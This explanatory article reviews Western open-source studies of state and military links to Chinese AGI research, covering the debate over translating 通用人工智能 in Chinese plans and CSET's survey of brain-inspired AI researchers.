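# Studies of state-linked artificial general intelligence research in China

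## What counts as a state link, and who looks for one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability at most cognitive tasks. Some Chinese institutes openly pursue it, and analysts in the United States, Europe and Australia have tried to work out who pays for their research, who directs it and who uses the results. The analysts use only publicly available material, most of it in Chinese, including journal papers, grant lists, job advertisements, procurement notices and government plans. This kind of intelligence work is usually called open-source analysis, though it is unrelated to open-source software.

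These studies look for a state link, which here means any documented tie between a research body and the Chinese government, Communist Party or military. The term covers both a university department whose salaries come out of the education budget and a laboratory that designs missile guidance. The difference between the two matters because many of the studies recommend export controls or an end to joint research.

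### The institutions that recur

The State Council, China's cabinet, oversees most public research through its ministries. The Ministry of Education supervises many leading universities. The Ministry of Science and Technology gives research grants, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the defence industry through an agency called SASTIND. Individual scholars apply to the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), a civilian funder. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) describes the NSFC as the main sponsor of state grants to individuals.

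The Chinese Academy of Sciences is directly under the State Council and runs 107 research institutes. Its duties include advising the Party and the government and carrying out any tasks they assign. According to its annual accounts, *2025年度部门决算*, the Academy had an income of 135.1 billion yuan in 2025 (about $19.5 billion). Some 43% was direct state appropriation, and 49% was earnings from research and related work. In The Wire China's *The Long Arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, the journalist Savannah Billman treats such earnings as business revenue and concludes that the Academy does not depend wholly on government grants. Her conclusion is correct, but the label "business revenue" is slightly misleading, because the accounts add up only if the earnings include 5.3 billion yuan in grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC).

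The same bookkeeping matters more at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA), the AI institute that appears most often in the cases. CASIA's *2023年度部门决算* reports income of 1.26 billion yuan for 2023, of which 46% was direct appropriation. State grants from NSFC and the national key research programme are again counted as earnings, and adding them back raises the state's share to at least 61%. Any single figure for a Chinese institute's state funding therefore needs to be accompanied by a list of the income lines it includes.

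Two Beijing institutes have easily confused names. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) dates from late 2020 and has state backing. Its Chinese name includes the phrase 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a separate non-profit that the city government and the science ministry have supported since 2018.

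Chinese universities vary widely in their military ties. Among the most closely tied are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group overseen by the industry ministry that includes Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. In *China Defence Universities Tracker*, Alex Joske (2019) found that about half of the Seven Sons' research spending went to defence work and that just under 30% of their employed graduates joined the defence sector. He also counted 101 agreements since 1999 under which SASTIND or its predecessor helps to build up 61 other universities, including Tsinghua and Peking, by supporting defence laboratories and making it easier for the universities to join military projects. Each agreement covers a whole university, so it is weak evidence about any one laboratory.

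These agreements are part of military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the civilian and defence sectors. President Hu Jintao promoted it in 2007, and Xi Jinping later made it a national strategy. Joske adds that the barriers between the military and the rest of society have not disappeared. How far the policy reaches in practice is still disputed.

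The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the Party's armed force and has its own universities and research institutes. Twelve large state-owned conglomerates supply much of its equipment. When the PLA buys from outsiders, it often publishes a procurement notice, and many notices require bidders to hold a security credential. These credentials have three tiers, roughly equivalent to top secret, secret and confidential. More than 150 universities held a credential by November 2017.

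Private firms get their money from customers and investors, and no ministry runs them day to day, but their origins can still tie them to the state. The Academy supported both the chip designer Cambricon and the computer maker Lenovo. Hanna Dohmen, an analyst whom Billman interviewed, says the Academy's relationship with such firms usually continues through joint projects and shared staff.

### Six kinds of link

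Reports on these bodies tend to mention "ties" or "links" without specifying what kind. Six kinds recur, and each is supported by different evidence.

| Kind of link | What it means | Where analysts find it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative control | A government, Party or military body supervises the laboratory or approves its budget | Budgets, charters, official directories |
| Funding | State money pays for the work | Accounts, grant lists, acknowledgements in papers |
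| Personnel | Someone holds posts in both places, or has moved from one to the other | CVs, job advertisements, committee lists |
| Co-authorship | Researchers from both places publish together | Author affiliations |
| Procurement | The laboratory sells to a state or military body, or buys from one | Tender notices, contract awards |
| Documented military use | A military unit has put the laboratory's work to use | Equipment records, military newspapers, official statements |

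Co-authorship is the easiest to study in bulk, through bibliometrics: the counting and mapping of publications by author, institution, topic, funder or citation.

Suppose a provincial university has a laboratory that builds cameras to judge when pears are ripe. The provincial education department supervises the university and approves its budget, which is administrative control. An NSFC grant pays for the cameras. The laboratory's deputy director used to teach at a PLA engineering university and still sits on a committee there. Last year he and two former colleagues from that university published a paper on recognising objects half hidden by leaves.

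An analyst could accurately document control, funding, personnel and co-authorship in an afternoon, even though no soldier has ever used anything the laboratory made. A careful analyst would record military use as a possibility, since the camera in the paper finds pears behind leaves and might also find vehicles. A stronger claim would require a contract award from a military unit, and then some record of the system in service. The four entries are also less independent than they look, because they all rest on the university being public and one man having changed jobs.

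A lack of public evidence does not rule out a military link, because a state would keep military use out of public documents. CASIA says in its 2023 accounts that when a budget item is classified, it publishes only the total for the wider category. Subtracting the published items from those totals leaves about 688 million yuan without a breakdown, close to half of the year's spending. That suggests a good deal of secret work, but does not show whether the customer was the army, the police or a civilian ministry. Names can also obscure a defence link. Joske found defence laboratories whose official English titles omit the word "defence", and a class of Ministry of Education laboratories marked only as "B-category".

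Some official evidence of military involvement is hard to use. The Chinese Academy of Sciences says it supported the September 2025 military parade with more than 100 technical products, but that passage does not identify the products or the institutes that made them. They may not all have been weapons, since a parade also needs broadcasting and weather equipment.

Two attempts to identify the Academy's defence-linked institutes show how much the result depends on the criteria. The University of Marburg's *RAND Europe Launches Chinese Academy of Sciences Directory* (2026) describes how RAND Europe, a policy research institute, assessed 50 of the Academy's units using six indicators. Billman reports that RAND judged 17 of them to be core defence partners, a category that can be based on defence contracts, military patents or advice to PLA bodies. The US Commerce Department has put 11 of the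 Academy's institutes on its Entity List of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence. Only three institutes appear in both groups. This small overlap does not prove either list wrong, because the department can list a body for reasons other than defence work, but it does mean that one list cannot be used as a substitute for the other.

### Public money in China and the United States

The Chinese government oversees and funds nearly all of the country's academic institutions, according to *Eyes Wide Open* (Stoff and Tiffert, 2021), a study of the Chinese Academy of Sciences Institute of Automation (CASIA) for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. State funding alone therefore hardly distinguishes one Chinese laboratory from another. CASIA's 2024 budget, *2024年度部门预算*, includes a canteen renovation and 13.2 million yuan for measuring sugarcane plants in order to breed better ones.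 It is more informative to know which part of the state paid, and for what.

If military funding counts as a state link, some American universities have one. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied 7,187 documents in which the US Department of Defense invited research proposals between 2007 and 2023. Carnegie Mellon University, a leading AI centre, gets 42% of its research funding from the department. Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic research" obscures how much the funding influences the work. One fellowship programme invites ambitious "blue sky" ideas but requires them to relate to long-term national security needs. Its suggested topics include neural research that could lead to brain-machine interfaces connecting "warfighters" to future AI agents.

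These documents record what the department hoped to fund, so they are not evidence that anyone built such a device. The same limit would apply to a Chinese call for proposals in the same words. By the funding test alone, Carnegie Mellon has a closer tie to its country's military than a Chinese laboratory that depends on NSFC grants has to China's.

The comparison has limits, because Carnegie Mellon is a private university, no ministry supervises it, and by default its policy requires that researchers be free to publish military-funded work. Stoff and Tiffert stress that the Academy is a central government body that sets its priorities by the aims of the party-state, so a foreign partner faces a strong possibility that the state will divert joint research to police or defence purposes. Joske concedes that many countries use universities and private industry for military ends, but cites Lorand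 Laskai's judgement that the Chinese effort is more far-reaching than its American equivalent. These are good reasons to expect more military use of civilian research in China as a whole, but a claim about a particular laboratory still needs evidence from that laboratory.

### Who does the looking

The central studies come from William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, D.C. Hannas is a linguist by training. According to his CSET profile, *William Hannas*, he began his career working on submarines and breaking foreign ciphers. He later joined the Central Intelligence Agency, where he monitored Asian-language publications for its Open Source Enterprise and rose to the Senior Intelligence Service.

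That background shapes both his method and his advice. Hannas told Mercy Kuo, in *China's National Power and Artificial Intelligence*, that China has a dedicated service for following foreign science through open sources and that the United States lacks one. Before a House hearing in 2023, he called the American effort "frankly pathetic", as The Washington Times (2023) reported. His studies describe Chinese research and also demonstrate a kind of monitoring that he wants Washington to pay for. His advocacy is relevant when he moves from a document to a warning, but it is no reason to doubt the documents he cites, which others can look up. Other CSET analysts work separately on related topics. For example, *Fueling China's Innovation* (McFaul, Dohmen and colleagues, 2024) traces the Academy's role in Chinese science.

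The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published Joske's report and maintains the database that came with it. The US State Department helped pay for the 2019 launch. ASPI explains in *The 2025 expansion* (2025) that it rates each university from low to very high risk by how close it is to the military and security services, using factors such as the number of defence laboratories, the supervising agency and known cases of espionage. It says the result is "not a blacklist". The single grade combines several kinds of link, so a university can score high without any documented military use of its research. ASPI gives no grade to the Academy's institutes, including CASIA, which it added in September 2026.

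Stoff and Tiffert examined a single institute, CASIA, in depth. From more than 1,200 publication records for 2014 to 2020 and supplementary research, they found that it had partnered with the PLA, all of the Seven Sons, five defence conglomerates and a division of the nuclear weapons complex. They say they did not assess whether the research was mature enough or suitable for defence programmes, so their list is strong evidence of partnership but not of use.

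The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, works largely from Chinese plans and official media. In *The PRC's Robotics Industry*, its analyst Sunny Cheung laid out a series of these plans for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Congress also conducts its own investigations. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, covers research funded by the Defense Department that involved Chinese partners.

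News organisations have broken several of the stories, often drawing on the same experts. *Newsweek* quoted Hannas in its reporting on a Chinese technology-intelligence platform called "Supermind", profiled a CSET report on Chinese approaches to AGI, and published an opinion article by Hannas and Chang. A claim that appears in both news coverage and research reports may therefore come from a single source.

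China specialists who study industrial policy and the economics of technology dispute these conclusions most often. Many of them read the same state plans as a programme for using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, with AGI a minor theme or absent. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has argued more generally that national power depends less on inventing a technology first than on spreading it through the economy. Hannas and his colleagues answer that China is doing both.

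## What Chinese state plans mean by "general artificial intelligence"

Much of the case that the Chinese government is pursuing AGI rests on one phrase, 通用人工智能. The first two characters, 通用, mean "all-purpose" or "in general use", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". Fynn Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, lists three English translations of the whole phrase, "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and says that the choice depends on context.

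A reader in Washington who finds the term translated as "AGI" in a Chinese plan will take it as a commitment to build human-level AI, whereas "general-purpose AI" could describe the chatbots that Chinese companies already sell.

Chinese readers face the same ambiguity. In *论通用人工智能之"通"*, a philosophical article on the phrase, Yan distinguishes two senses of "general": not confined to a particular field, and resembling human intelligence. A system could easily be general in the first sense and fall far short of the second.

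These are the documents at the centre of the dispute:

| Date | Document and issuing body | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan, State Council | 通用人工智能 once in a list of basic research topics |
| April 2023 | Readout of a Politburo meeting | Attach importance to developing 通用人工智能 |
| May 2023 | Measures on general AI, Beijing city government | 通用人工智能 in the title, and "new paths" toward it |
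| After April 2023 | Funding call, industry ministry | 通用人工智能 as one of several focus areas |
| April 2025 | Notice on general AI, Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission | 通用人工智能 as a heading for five subfields |
| June 2025 | Readout of an industry ministry meeting | "General large models" (通用大模型) |
| August 2025 | Opinions on the "AI+" action, State Council | Large models and agents, in the passages analysts cite |
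| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Explore development paths for 通用人工智能 |

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from October 2025, makes the fullest argument for reading the plans as a drive toward AGI. It describes a continuous shift since 2017, in which AGI moved "from implicit objective to explicit policy goal". It also argues that the Party treats frontier research and wide deployment as two halves of one strategy, so a plan that focuses on using AI in factories and hospitals does not show indifference to AGI. That is a fair answer to anyone who only counts the applications in a plan, but it does not show that the plans include AGI, which depends on their wording.

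The opposing view is that officials mean general-purpose AI. In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, presented both positions in a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". It judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy.

### A research topic in the 2017 plan

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, issued in July 2017, aims to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. The phrase "general artificial intelligence" appears in a box of basic research topics. The entry on "big data intelligence theory" lists "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general artificial intelligence" (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论) after items on language understanding and on decisions with incomplete information.

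The Jamestown Foundation translates this as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists on Chinese technology policy, has "data-driven common AI data models and theories". The second "data" looks like a slip, since the Chinese word means "mathematical". Both readings are grammatical, because 通用 can describe either the intelligence or the models. If it describes the models, the topic is mathematics that many AI systems could share, which has little to do with AGI.

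General AI does not appear in the plan's targets for 2020, 2025 or 2030, so they do not support the interpretation that the plan aims for AGI. For 2030, the State Council wanted major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, and a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. One passage describes learning and reflection that "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but it concerns hybrid intelligence, in which people and machines work together.

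The Jamestown Foundation also relies on a passage about AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, generalisation usually means performing well on data that was not used in training, which developers want even in a system that only reads X-rays. The State Council put the passage under machine learning theory, next to adaptive and autonomous learning, so the technical meaning is more likely.

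One article on the same question states in its title that the 2017 plan "did not include a goal of building AGI". A commenter who linked to it in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, summarised its argument as a case for "general-purpose artificial intelligence" as the better translation. The commenter found this compelling, but added that the phrase is "genuinely ambiguous" and could refer to something like AGI. The claim in the article's title is correct under either translation, because the State Council set out its goals by date and the phrase appears in a box of research topics, not among those goals.

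### The Politburo's sentence of April 2023

According to Heide, central plans rarely mentioned general systems in the years that followed. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In late April 2023 the Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Party, promoted general AI in a readout for the first time. It said that China should attach importance to developing general AI, build an innovation ecosystem for it and take care to prevent risks.

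The readout had only one sentence on general AI, and state newspapers soon began to explain it. The *Economic Daily*, which communicates the Party's economic policies, quoted the sentence and defined general AI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition describes more than a versatile office tool, but it does not use human ability as a benchmark.

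The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary on 26 June 2023 that predicted a new industrial transformation driven by what *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023), a South China Morning Post story carried by The Star, translated as "artificial general intelligence". The commentary expected the technology to benefit office work, biopharmaceuticals, remote sensing and meteorology. Given that list, the English term "AGI" implies much more than the commentary claimed.

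ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites a *People's Daily* article from about the same time, possibly the same one. The article referred to the Politburo meeting, contrasted specialised AI with general-purpose AI, and described the latter as in its "early stages". The Skeptic argues that after a major announcement, Party media usually publish clarifications that tell officials how to interpret it. If so, this article is better evidence of the intended meaning than any dictionary definition. The contrast between specialised and general-purpose AI corresponds to the first of Yan's two senses.

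People who think the Politburo meant human-level AI can make two arguments. First, almost everyone in the field was talking about AGI in the spring of 2023, so the Politburo's members almost certainly knew the stronger meaning when they chose the phrase. Second, in February 2025 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published an article by Gao Wen, the head of Pengcheng Laboratory, who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI. Gao wrote of a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI", using a common name for human-level AI, and called AI a commanding height in competition between great powers. However, an article by a senior scientist is not an official explanation of a Politburo decision.

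The industry ministry responded modestly, making general AI a focus area in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. According to ChinaTalk, the projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, by 2025. The Skeptic calls that negligible compared with American clusters. The ministry seems to have had large language models of ordinary size in mind, although it may have set a low target because officials expected a chip shortage.

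### Cities and provinces

Local governments have used the phrase most freely. Beijing came first, with its "Several Measures for Promoting the Innovation and Development of General Artificial Intelligence" of May 2023. As Heide describes them, these measures and a companion "partnership plan" mostly deal with the needs of companies that train large models:

- The city would pool and subsidise computing power through Alibaba's cloud business and a Beijing supercomputing centre, and would draw on Tianjin and Hebei for more.
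- Nine initial members would form a "data partnership" to supply training data.
- Independent non-profit bodies would develop tests for models, and regulators would assess the security of any model with "social mobilisation capabilities".

Most of this would fit the title "measures to promote large models". However, the city also promised to explore "new paths" toward general AI through embodied and brain-inspired systems, and it took an interest in "intent alignment", the problem of making an AI system pursue what its users actually want. Companies were already selling large models, so the search for new paths implies a different goal. Beijing officials therefore seem to have used "general AI" to mean both an industry they wanted to subsidise in 2023 and a more capable technology that did not yet exist. Heide concludes that policy had clearly shifted toward the kind of AI that OpenAI and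 DeepMind were developing, which reasonably describes both.

Elsewhere, the term is mostly used in its everyday sense. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" that attracted more than 120 enterprises. Days later Anhui province, which has a three-year action plan for general AI, co-hosted a similar national competition for more than 300 project teams, with subsidies for winners who moved their projects to the province. Both competitions were for applications, and AGI has not been built, so "general AI" here must mean the models available at the time. The Jamestown Foundation nevertheless counts both events as steps toward AGI.

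Chinese journalists wrote in the same way. Huanqiu's *人工智能产业布局提速*, a 2023 report on the rush of local plans, opens by describing disruptive technologies in general AI and other fields that are already changing how people work and live. It then warns against everyone rushing in at once and duplicating projects. Local officials have good reason to put a phrase in a title once the Politburo has used it, so its spread across provinces is weaker evidence than the number of plans suggests.

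Shanghai's notice of April 2025 is harder to classify. The city's economy and informatisation commission divided "new generation" general AI into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. Some Chinese researchers hope to reach human-like intelligence through embodied or brain-inspired AI. But scientific intelligence normally means AI tools for research, which can be highly specialised. The commission was probably using "general AI" as a heading for the technologies that came after chatbots.

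### "Large models" and "agents"

The Jamestown Foundation argues that the decisive change came in mid-2025, when AGI moved from local trials into national strategy. However, the term "general artificial intelligence" is hardest to find in the documents it cites as evidence.

In June 2025 the industry ministry held a meeting on AI in manufacturing and told its units to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models". "General" here means "not specialised", because the ministry was contrasting these models with ones built for a single industry. Both kinds were already on the market. The Jamestown Foundation nonetheless concludes that AGI had been "written into the operating system of national industrial strategy".

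The State Council's AI+ opinions followed in August. In the passages that the Jamestown Foundation quotes, they call for new smart devices and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), large models for science, and companies that sell models and agents as a service. The terms "AGI-adjacent capabilities" and "applied AGI" are the Jamestown Foundation's own. It also treats the opinions' milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 as evidence that AGI had become part of national planning. The first two milestones are for smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These are adoption rates, so China could meet both without progress toward human-level AI, and building such AI would not guarantee meeting them.

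The Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025 is similarly difficult to interpret. Xi called for breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and for hardware and software that China controls. The Jamestown Foundation describes this as "a tacit endorsement of AGI". The official summary, which CSET published in English as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), has "Be Strongly Oriented Toward Applications" in its headline. The session was not purely about applications, since Xi also asked for frontier research, but a tacit endorsement would not make AGI an explicit policy goal.

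A deeper problem is the argument's premise that "frontier", in the Party's vocabulary, "has always encompassed AGI models". On that premise, almost any support for basic AI research counts as support for AGI, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese AI policy that would count against the thesis. The article also contradicts itself by quoting 通用人工智能 from the 2017 plan and later stating that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the phrase. It leaves out the Politburo's sentence of April 2023, which was the best evidence then available for its case.

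The Jamestown Foundation establishes that the leadership wants China to lead in both the most advanced models and their use, and that several local governments run programmes in the name of general AI. In October 2025, the claim that AGI was an explicit national goal went further than the documents. *Chasing artificial general intelligence*, a July 2025 paper by the consultancy Sinolytics, stated that China had not officially designated AGI as a national goal, but noted that the idea had grown steadily in policy and business.

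### The 2026 plan and how much it weighs

The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, covers 2026 to 2030. One sentence in it encourages innovation in multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and ends with 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI".

Specialists still disagree over the translation. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute translates the phrase as "artificial general intelligence". He and three others translated the 2017 plan, where they rendered the same characters as "common AI". Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, argues in the same forum that the phrase means "general-purpose" AI, where "general" describes the tool's uses, whereas American definitions emphasise human-like intelligence.

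The general-purpose reading is weaker here than for the earlier documents. By 2026 Chinese companies had been selling general-purpose models for about three years, so the government had little reason to explore paths toward them. The sentence also places general AI after agents and embodied AI, as something further off. Costigan describes it as a longer-term goal and a worthwhile pursuit for researchers, which fits AGI better than it fits Costigan's own translation. The most natural reading is that the planners meant AI well beyond current models and did not specify whether it had to match human abilities.

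The plan also gives general AI very little space. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, against six in its 2021 predecessor, but general AI appears in only part of one sentence. The Government Work Report of the same month, in which the premier sets out the year's tasks, does not mention AGI. Costigan infers that the leadership considers the subject worth studying but not urgent.

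The five-year plan is the most authoritative document in the table. The national legislature approves it, and ministries and provinces then write matching plans. A participant in the online discussion mentioned above argues that its priorities usually feed into the criteria for promoting provincial leaders, and that it therefore commits resources in a way the 2017 plan did not. This mechanism works best for things that officials can count, such as factories or kilometres of railway. It is less suited to the clause "explore development paths", which sets no measurable target.

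Other specialists think the plan has less practical force. Triolo says five-year plans became high-level guidance long ago. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, calls this one "long on aspirations and short on specifics".

A State Council plan or set of opinions ranks below the five-year plan but covers a single subject in detail. Ministries still decide how to carry it out, and they can narrow it considerably. The industry ministry's action plan for 2018 to 2020, which DigiChina's *Translation* presents in English, was meant to carry out the State Council's 2017 plan but focused on bringing AI into manufacturing. A ministry's notice or funding call binds fewer people than these plans, but it usually comes with money, a deadline and a task that someone can check. Municipal measures apply in only one city but are often the most concrete, since a city can decide which companies get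 subsidised computing time.

The most authoritative Chinese sources give the least detail about general AI. The Politburo and the five-year plan each give the phrase one sentence. The industry ministry and the cities fund work on it, and have focused mostly on large models. Evidence of a national AGI programme would need both authority and detail, for example a State Council document that defined general AI by its abilities and gave named bodies a budget and a date. The NSFC's 2025 guide for research projects on general AI is a smaller step of that kind.

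### CSET's two definitions

CSET's own publications differ on how to translate the Chinese term. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) rejected "AGI" as ambiguous and too closely associated with human-level intelligence. They preferred "general AI", and argued that the Chinese word order was an advantage because it puts "general" before the whole expression "artificial intelligence", so the phrase can simply mean AI with a wide range. The English order puts "general" next to "intelligence", which invites a comparison with the human mind.

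They supported this with the hundreds of Chinese documents they had examined, in which the phrase fitted a search for "more broadly capable" AI that might turn out less capable than people, comparable to them or better. They cited GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, as an example of the trend from narrow to wide uses. They also considered it unproductive to frame the subject as a question of who reaches AGI first.

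By 2025, Hannas, Chang and colleagues had changed both the definition and the framing. In January, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) kept the words "general artificial intelligence" but defined them as a hypothetical state in which computers reach or exceed human skills at most or all tasks. In May, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) used "AGI" and defined it as intelligence that matches or exceeds human skills at most cognitive operations. It said that China and the United States "are in a race" to build AGI and called it China's "national goal". *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) continued in the same terms in December.

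Hannas and Chang defended the newer position in an interview with Kuo for The Diplomat. Having by then studied thousands of Chinese documents, they said that the Chinese and English terms "are used interchangeably" and that Chinese authors often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese phrase. They also noted that Ben Goertzel, an American researcher, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and that a colleague of his, Pei Wang, proposed 通用人工智能 as the Chinese name for the same concept. They consider the question settled and believe both countries have the same end goal in mind.

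The phrase's history shows what it meant to the researchers who introduced it, but is weaker evidence of what it meant to the officials who adopted it twenty years later, when chatbots were in the news. The brackets are more useful because they fix the phrase's meaning in any document that contains them, but neither the Politburo's 2023 sentence nor the one in the 2026 five-year plan has them.

Chinese usage itself may have changed between the two CSET positions. In a Chinese-language speech in September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, used the English abbreviations and said that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Some scientists avoid the ambiguity by reversing the word order. In Tsinghua AIR's *AI时代要给创业者、科研人员、企业更多信心* (2023), the computer scientist Zhang Yaqin uses the term 人工通用智能, literally "artificial general intelligence". The 2022 CSET report called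 that form rare and expressed hope that it would not become common.

CSET's translators, however, kept using "general purpose" after its analysts changed their wording. In January 2025 they published an English version of an interview with Zhu Songchun, the director of BIGAI, in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025). In a note, they explain that they chose "general purpose" because Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition, and they cite the 2022 report. Zhu fits this explanation poorly, since he says in the interview that general AI must align with human logical thinking and recommends a test modelled on those for human infants.

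Readers comparing CSET's earlier and later studies therefore need to check the Chinese, because a change from "general AI" to "AGI" in the English may not reflect any change in a Chinese institute's work. The Wuhan study by Hannas and colleagues uses both translations in one sentence about a 2021 plan by CASIA, Huawei and a local development zone. It translates 通用人工智能 as "General Artificial Intelligence" in the name of a computing platform and as "AGI" in the description of the platform's purpose.

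## Studies of brain-inspired research: surveys and paper counts

It is unclear from Chinese plans whether the government wants AGI, so CSET's analysts have also studied what scientists expect, where they work and what they publish. In *China AI-Brain Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020) described a nationwide effort since 2016 to "merge" artificial and human intelligence, covering brain-inspired AI, connectomics (the mapping of the brain's wiring) and brain-computer interfaces. They rated China's chance of reaching AGI soon as low and wrote that nothing in their data justified an AI "race".

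The paper distinguishes three senses of "brain-inspired". In the broadest sense, all AI counts as brain-inspired, because artificial neural networks borrowed the idea of connected neurons. In the "weak" sense, engineers try to reproduce a mental skill, such as reasoning about causes, but their algorithm need not resemble anything in the brain. In the "strong" sense, researchers write mathematical descriptions of what neurons do and run them on a computer.

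Hannas and colleagues say the strong sense is their main concern but is hard to isolate in practice. They found that many of the projects funded by the NSFC's grants for neuroscience-inspired AI were better described as traditional AI.

### The China Brain Project and its institutes

The Chinese government approved the 15-year China Brain Project in March 2016. Its planners call the design "one body, two wings". The body is research into how the brain produces thought. One wing is the diagnosis and treatment of brain disease. The other, which includes the project's AI work, is brain-inspired computing and brain-computer interfaces.

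The State Council's science plan of July 2016 made brain research a major project but did not do the same for AI. Its AI plan a year later used the character for "brain" 27 times and gave brain-related work two of the eight areas of basic theory. This shows that the State Council wanted brain-inspired AI, and it is much firmer evidence than the plan's single mention of general AI. However, a government might want brain-inspired AI for cheaper chips or better medicine as well as for AGI.

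Some of the scientists were more explicit. Zeng Yi, Liu Chenglin and Tan Tieniu wrote in 2016 that machines should eventually "reach and go beyond human-level intelligence". Tan was also a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Pu Muming, who directs the Academy's brain research centre in Shanghai, wrote with five colleagues of the "grand challenge of making a general AI". Hannas and colleagues chose 12 papers by leading figures, so the quotations show what some of the project's leaders wanted but not how many of their colleagues agreed.

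The paper then lists 30 institutes that work mainly on brain-inspired AI, connectomics or brain-computer interfaces. Tsinghua University's centre designs brain-inspired chips, and CASIA's builds computer models of cognition. Others, such as a school of brain medicine in Hangzhou and an institute for brain disease in Shenzhen, have medical purposes independent of AI. Most of the documented state links are administrative control or funding, but one is military. The Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing, which the city's science commission set up, has the PLA Academy of Military Science as a partner. The paper does not say what the academy contributes.

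Hannas and colleagues also compare average founding dates, which are 2013 for the 30 brain institutes and 2017 for China's new AI colleges and institutes. They take this as evidence that China combined brain science with AI before it focused on AI itself. But the list of AI colleges covers only 2015 to 2019, so its average could not have been earlier than 2015, while the brain institutes could date from any year. They call the comparison "imperfect", but this difference makes it weak evidence for their conclusion.

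Budgets are no better a measure of results. The Academy planned to spend 600 million yuan over ten years on a brain-mapping project that it later extended to AI. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute, an American brain research organisation, told the authors, who quote him in a footnote, that the project had so far "netted only modest new scientific insights".

Coverage of a recent study from Pu's centre shows how ordinary neuroscience can be presented as AI research. In October 2026, China Central Television's *神经元新发现或将重塑人工智能* described the study, which was done in mice, as likely to inspire the next generation of AI algorithms. The mice had to work out a hidden rule from sounds and adapt when the experimenters changed it. The researchers recorded living neurons with a microscope and found that a neuron's outermost branches carried the inferred rule while its body received the sound, so a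 single cell could compare the two. The finding may one day help AI designers, but so far it concerns only the auditory cortex of mice.

### A survey with 49 answers

The most quoted numbers in the 2020 study come from an online survey. Hannas and colleagues invited 390 specialists in brain-inspired AI and 452 generalists, who worked in AI or neuroscience but did not combine them. They wrote 42 questions in English, had them translated into Chinese and collected anonymous answers from 5 January to 4 March 2020. They sent reminders during the Spring Festival holiday, as COVID-19 was spreading. Only 49 people (5.8%) completed the survey.

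One question was "Will brain-inspired AI research lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI)", with AGI defined for respondents as "human-equivalent intelligence or better". People could also answer "don't know". Overall, 74% said yes.

| Answer | Specialists (24 people) | Generalists (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired AI will lead to AGI | 83% | 64% |
| Brain-inspired AI is "transformational" | 42% | 28% |
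| Has had NSFC funding | 92% | 79% |
| There is no concern in China about AI safety | 33% | 12% |

The 83% represents about 20 people and the 64% represents 16. If each group had been a random sample, the true figure could plausibly lie between 64% and 93% for all specialists and between 44% and 80% for all generalists. These ranges overlap so much that the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

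The respondents were not a random sample, because 94% of those invited did not complete the survey. People who were enthusiastic about the field, or comfortable with foreign researchers, had more reason to answer an American questionnaire. Some 86% of respondents had studied or worked abroad. The specialists' careers also depended on brain-inspired AI being worthwhile. The only certain finding is that about 36 of the 842 people invited, or 4%, expected brain-inspired AI to lead to AGI.

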